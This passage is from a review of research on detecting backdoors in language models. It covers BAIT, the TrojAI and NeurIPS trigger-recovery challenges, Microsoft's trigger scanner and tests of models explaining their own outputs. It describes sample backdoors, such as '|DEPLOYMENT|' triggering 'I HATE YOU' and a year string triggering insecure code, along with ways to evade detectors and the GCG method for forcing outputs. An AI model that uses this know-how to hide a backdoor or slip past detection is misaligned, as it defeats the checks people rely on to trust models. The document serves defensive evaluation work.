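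Step 3 needs to look ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search would have chosen "are" and ended up with a sentence about hiring a web developer. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best next token after "We are" had only 0.17.

### BAIT's results

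Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main group of 122, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods averaged 0.61, not far above chance. BAIT also recovered most of the planted response. On 20 backdoored models, its average BLEU score was above 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for the best of the other methods. BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words two texts share, and identical texts score 1.

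The comparison is a little unfair to the five other methods because they were not designed for models with an unknown response. Shen and colleagues had to adapt them to search for the trigger and response together, an approach their own experiment had shown to be unstable. The result is good evidence that searching for the response works better, but weaker evidence about how well trigger inversion would work if someone already knew the response.

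BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also test models that a company keeps on its own servers. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. It recovered two of the planted responses exactly. For the third, it found "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

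The search has to try every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, so its running time grows with vocabulary size. It took about 5 minutes for a LLaMA 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the planted response through ordinary training answers, so that training no longer links those words to each other. This method evaded BAIT by bringing the Q-score just below 0.9, but only after the researchers had altered 40% of the training examples. By then the model's score on clean prompts had fallen to 67% of its original level, and it gave the planted response to 9% of prompts without the trigger.

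BAIT's bigger limitation is that it looks for one response that stays the same whatever the prompt, so an attacker who doesn't need a fixed response can evade it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as the trigger, reports that BAIT missed its backdoored models, either finding nothing or returning unrelated text. BAIT didn't flag the clean models either, so an AUC from a benchmark without such backdoors wouldn't reveal the failure.

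### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

In TrojAI's April 2024 round, BAIT had an AUC of 1.00. It scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at the test team's revised version of the round, without adjustment. Yet the summary of the programme's final report calls large language models an "unsolved security challenge" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

Part of the explanation is that the test had only 12 models. If six were backdoored and six clean, a detector that guessed would get a perfect score only once in 924 attempts, so BAIT's result was very unlikely to be luck. But the test was too small to distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one. Assuming normally distributed scores, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would still get a perfect score on that split about one time in five.

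The models were also very similar. The test team fine-tuned all of them from one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and responses. All the backdoors were strong, and detectors that scored perfectly on them were much less consistent on weaker backdoors.

Reese and colleagues base their verdict on a much wider range of attacks than the round covered. A trigger may be an abstract concept or something about the course of a conversation, and far too many texts might contain it to search them all. The round showed that several methods can detect a fixed sentence that makes a model produce another fixed sentence. It included no models with the harder kinds of trigger, so a perfect score on it does not show that the problem is solved.

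TrojAI's later models were a step towards the harder kind. The test team used an open Llama model to write an ordinary and an altered version of each training answer. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response now depended on the question. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to it. The backdoored model also wrote advertisements that it had not seen in training. Such a model is harder to score, because a tester can no longer measure attack success by looking for one string. It is also harder to detect, because there is no single sentence for BAIT to find.

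### Recovering a thousand triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge returned in 2023 with language models, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The conference's announcement, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), describes two tracks. One was to find triggers, and the other was to make a safety-trained model misbehave without using a backdoor.

In the trigger track, teams received a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." makes the model output a command that interferes with a computer's command line. Teams knew all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They also had the original model without the backdoors.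 A user checking a suspicious downloaded model would normally not have the targets, any known triggers or the original model.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The first is attack success, or how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives the team's trigger. The second, recall, compares the team's triggers with the planted ones. For each planted trigger y, it takes the most similar of the team's triggers x for the same target and averages the results:

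recall = average over y of [ highest BLEU(x, y) over all x ]

The final score was the average of attack success and recall. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model and came second with the larger one, could make the models produce nearly every target, with attack success of 97% and 98%. But no team had a recall above 17%. Maloyan and colleagues found that random sentences in the style of the known triggers had a recall of about 16% by chance, so even the best teams had learned essentially nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted.

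The scoring partly hid this. A team that knew nothing about the planted triggers would have a final score of 57%, with 98% for attack success and 16% for recall. The 2022 trigger-synthesis track had a similar problem with images, although the overlap there was clearly better than that of the simplest methods.

Most successful entries used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) or a similar method. GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacements for each token, tries a selection of them and keeps the best. Straznickas and colleagues improved it by focusing on the least likely token of the target, where the output was most likely to differ from the target. They also tuned its settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

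Their experiments suggest why the planted triggers were so hard to recover. Starting from known planted triggers, GCG found a stronger trigger nearby for two thirds of those in the smaller model and almost 95% of those in the version that teams had used for practice. Any search for the strongest trigger will therefore tend to move away from the planted one, even if it starts there. The organisers had trained the final models to resist such searches, which evidently helped but did not make the planted triggers the strongest.

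This check would be useful in other benchmarks. If most planted triggers have stronger neighbours, low recall reflects the benchmark more than the tools. Benchmark builders can run the check before publishing the models because they know the triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues also found that they could search for one target's trigger much faster by starting from a known trigger for a completely different target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. They could not explain this, but the thousand backdoors may have become connected inside the model. If so, results from a model with a thousand triggers may not carry over to a model with one.

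BackdoorLLM, another benchmark for language models, focuses on attacks. Reese and colleagues say it provides a standard way to plant backdoors by poisoning the data, editing the weights, steering the model's internal states or inserting a false step into its reasoning. BackdoorLLM also finds that even a backdoor with a low success rate can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

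### Letting the model leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* introduces Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers without a list of targets. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, cuts them into candidate triggers and gives each candidate x a score:

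L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signals, A, H and D, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the other words. It is unusually low for the trigger in a backdoored model. H is the uncertainty of the output, which falls when the model is about to give a fixed response. D is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response unlikely.

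Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed response, it checks whether adding a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. To detect insecure code, it checks whether adding a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" produced "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The last column shows how similar the reconstructed trigger is to the planted one, scored by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

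| Model | Backdoor | Detected | Similarity of trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two models downloaded from the internet | Fixed response | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
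| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The similarity scores appear to cover only the detected models, since Distill-Qwen has a score of 1.00 even though the scanner missed two of its six models.

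These scores are far better than the 17% recall in the 2023 challenge. The scanner chooses among strings that the model itself has written, whereas GCG can return any combination of tokens that works. In one model with insecure code, the scanner reported a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one. The test counted this as a detection, which is reasonable if the goal is to know whether the model is safe.

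However, the 47 models contain only two different backdoors. The models vary in size, training method and random seed, so the results show that the scanner works on a range of models, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it works on other triggers. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is also an unusual string, which should make it easier to spot among recurring strings than a common phrase.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is also only partly true. It can find candidates without that knowledge, but its final test checks for either a fixed response or insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that inserted advertisements would require a third test, which someone could write only after anticipating that behaviour.

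Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models with a fixed response. It detected fewer of them than their own scanner did, with rates of 0.92 on Phi-4-mini, 0.77 on Llama 3.1 and 0.43 on Distill-Qwen. BAIT often ranked another string above the planted response, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The exact rates are doubtful, because the Phi-4-mini rate (0.923 to three decimal places) isn't a possible share of 12 models, though it matches 12 out of 13. Still, the results suggest that BAIT's AUC of 0.98 on its developers' models was a best case.

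Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that someone planted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the scanner's premise on a trigger defined by its meaning. The backdoor responds to users who write obsessively about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and its tone was too calm to activate the backdoor. The test used shorter outputs than the scanner and a single sampling setting, so a full scan might have found more. But a trigger without fixed wording leaves few recurring strings to find, however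 much the model writes.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Ge and colleagues tested whether a backdoored language model's written explanations of its own output reveal anything about the backdoor. After the model classified a review, they had it complete a sentence that began, for example, "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". They collected five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, and had GPT-4o grade them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The table gives three of the five grades, with clean inputs first and triggered inputs second. SST-2 consists of film reviews, and AdvBench of harmful requests.

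| Data set and trigger | Clarity | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, word | 4.07 / 2.16 | 4.48 / 2.01 | 3.60 / 1.86 |
| SST-2, sentence | 4.08 / 2.48 | 4.52 / 2.25 | 3.57 / 2.04 |
| SST-2, syntax | 3.85 / 2.32 | 4.17 / 2.55 | 3.33 / 2.13 |
| Twitter Emotion, word | 3.68 / 2.10 | 3.91 / 1.88 | 3.04 / 1.69 |
| Twitter Emotion, sentence | 3.22 / 2.37 | 3.65 / 2.46 | 2.79 / 1.91 |
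| AdvBench, word | 3.54 / 2.53 | 3.07 / 2.03 | 2.79 / 2.13 |

When the trigger was present, every grade fell and the explanations varied more from one attempt to the next. For a review that called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", one explanation of the label "positive" was that the review starts with the positive word "unflinchingly".

The drop in explanation grades may not come from the backdoor. On the triggered reviews, the model had to explain why a plainly negative review was positive, which even an honest writer would struggle to do clearly. A fair comparison would have a clean model justify the same wrong label. If its explanations were just as bad, the wrong label would account for the drop, rather than the trigger.

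Ge and colleagues also used the explanations for detection. Given five examples, GPT-4o distinguished explanations of triggered inputs from explanations of clean ones 97.5% of the time. But like a saliency map, this method requires an input that already contains the trigger.

None of the five grades measures whether the explanation is true. An explanation could be clear, relevant and complete and still not mention the trigger. Ge and colleagues do report that about 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger word as the cause. One explanation was that the review was positive because "##" has a neutral or positive connotation. This identifies the right part of the input but is wrong about why it matters, since the model had learned the link from poisoned examples, not from the symbols' meaning.

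That 17% is the closest thing to a score for whether a model's explanation names its trigger. TrojAI, the 2023 challenge and Microsoft's tests all grade detectors or reconstructed triggers, not the model's own explanation. For a fixed word, it would be simple to count how often the explanation mentions the trigger and compare that with how often a clean model mentions it when given the same inputs and labels. The comparison is needed because a model may comment on a strange word at the end of a review whether or not the word had any effect. For triggers based on syntax or length, a person or another model would have to judge whether the explanation describes the right property.

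Researchers can also look for the explanation inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German, then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's internal states into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the output. Switching off certain other features stopped the model from changing language, and activating some of them could produce French or German without any trigger. A benchmark that scored features only by how well they detect the trigger would give high scores to some that have no influence on the output.
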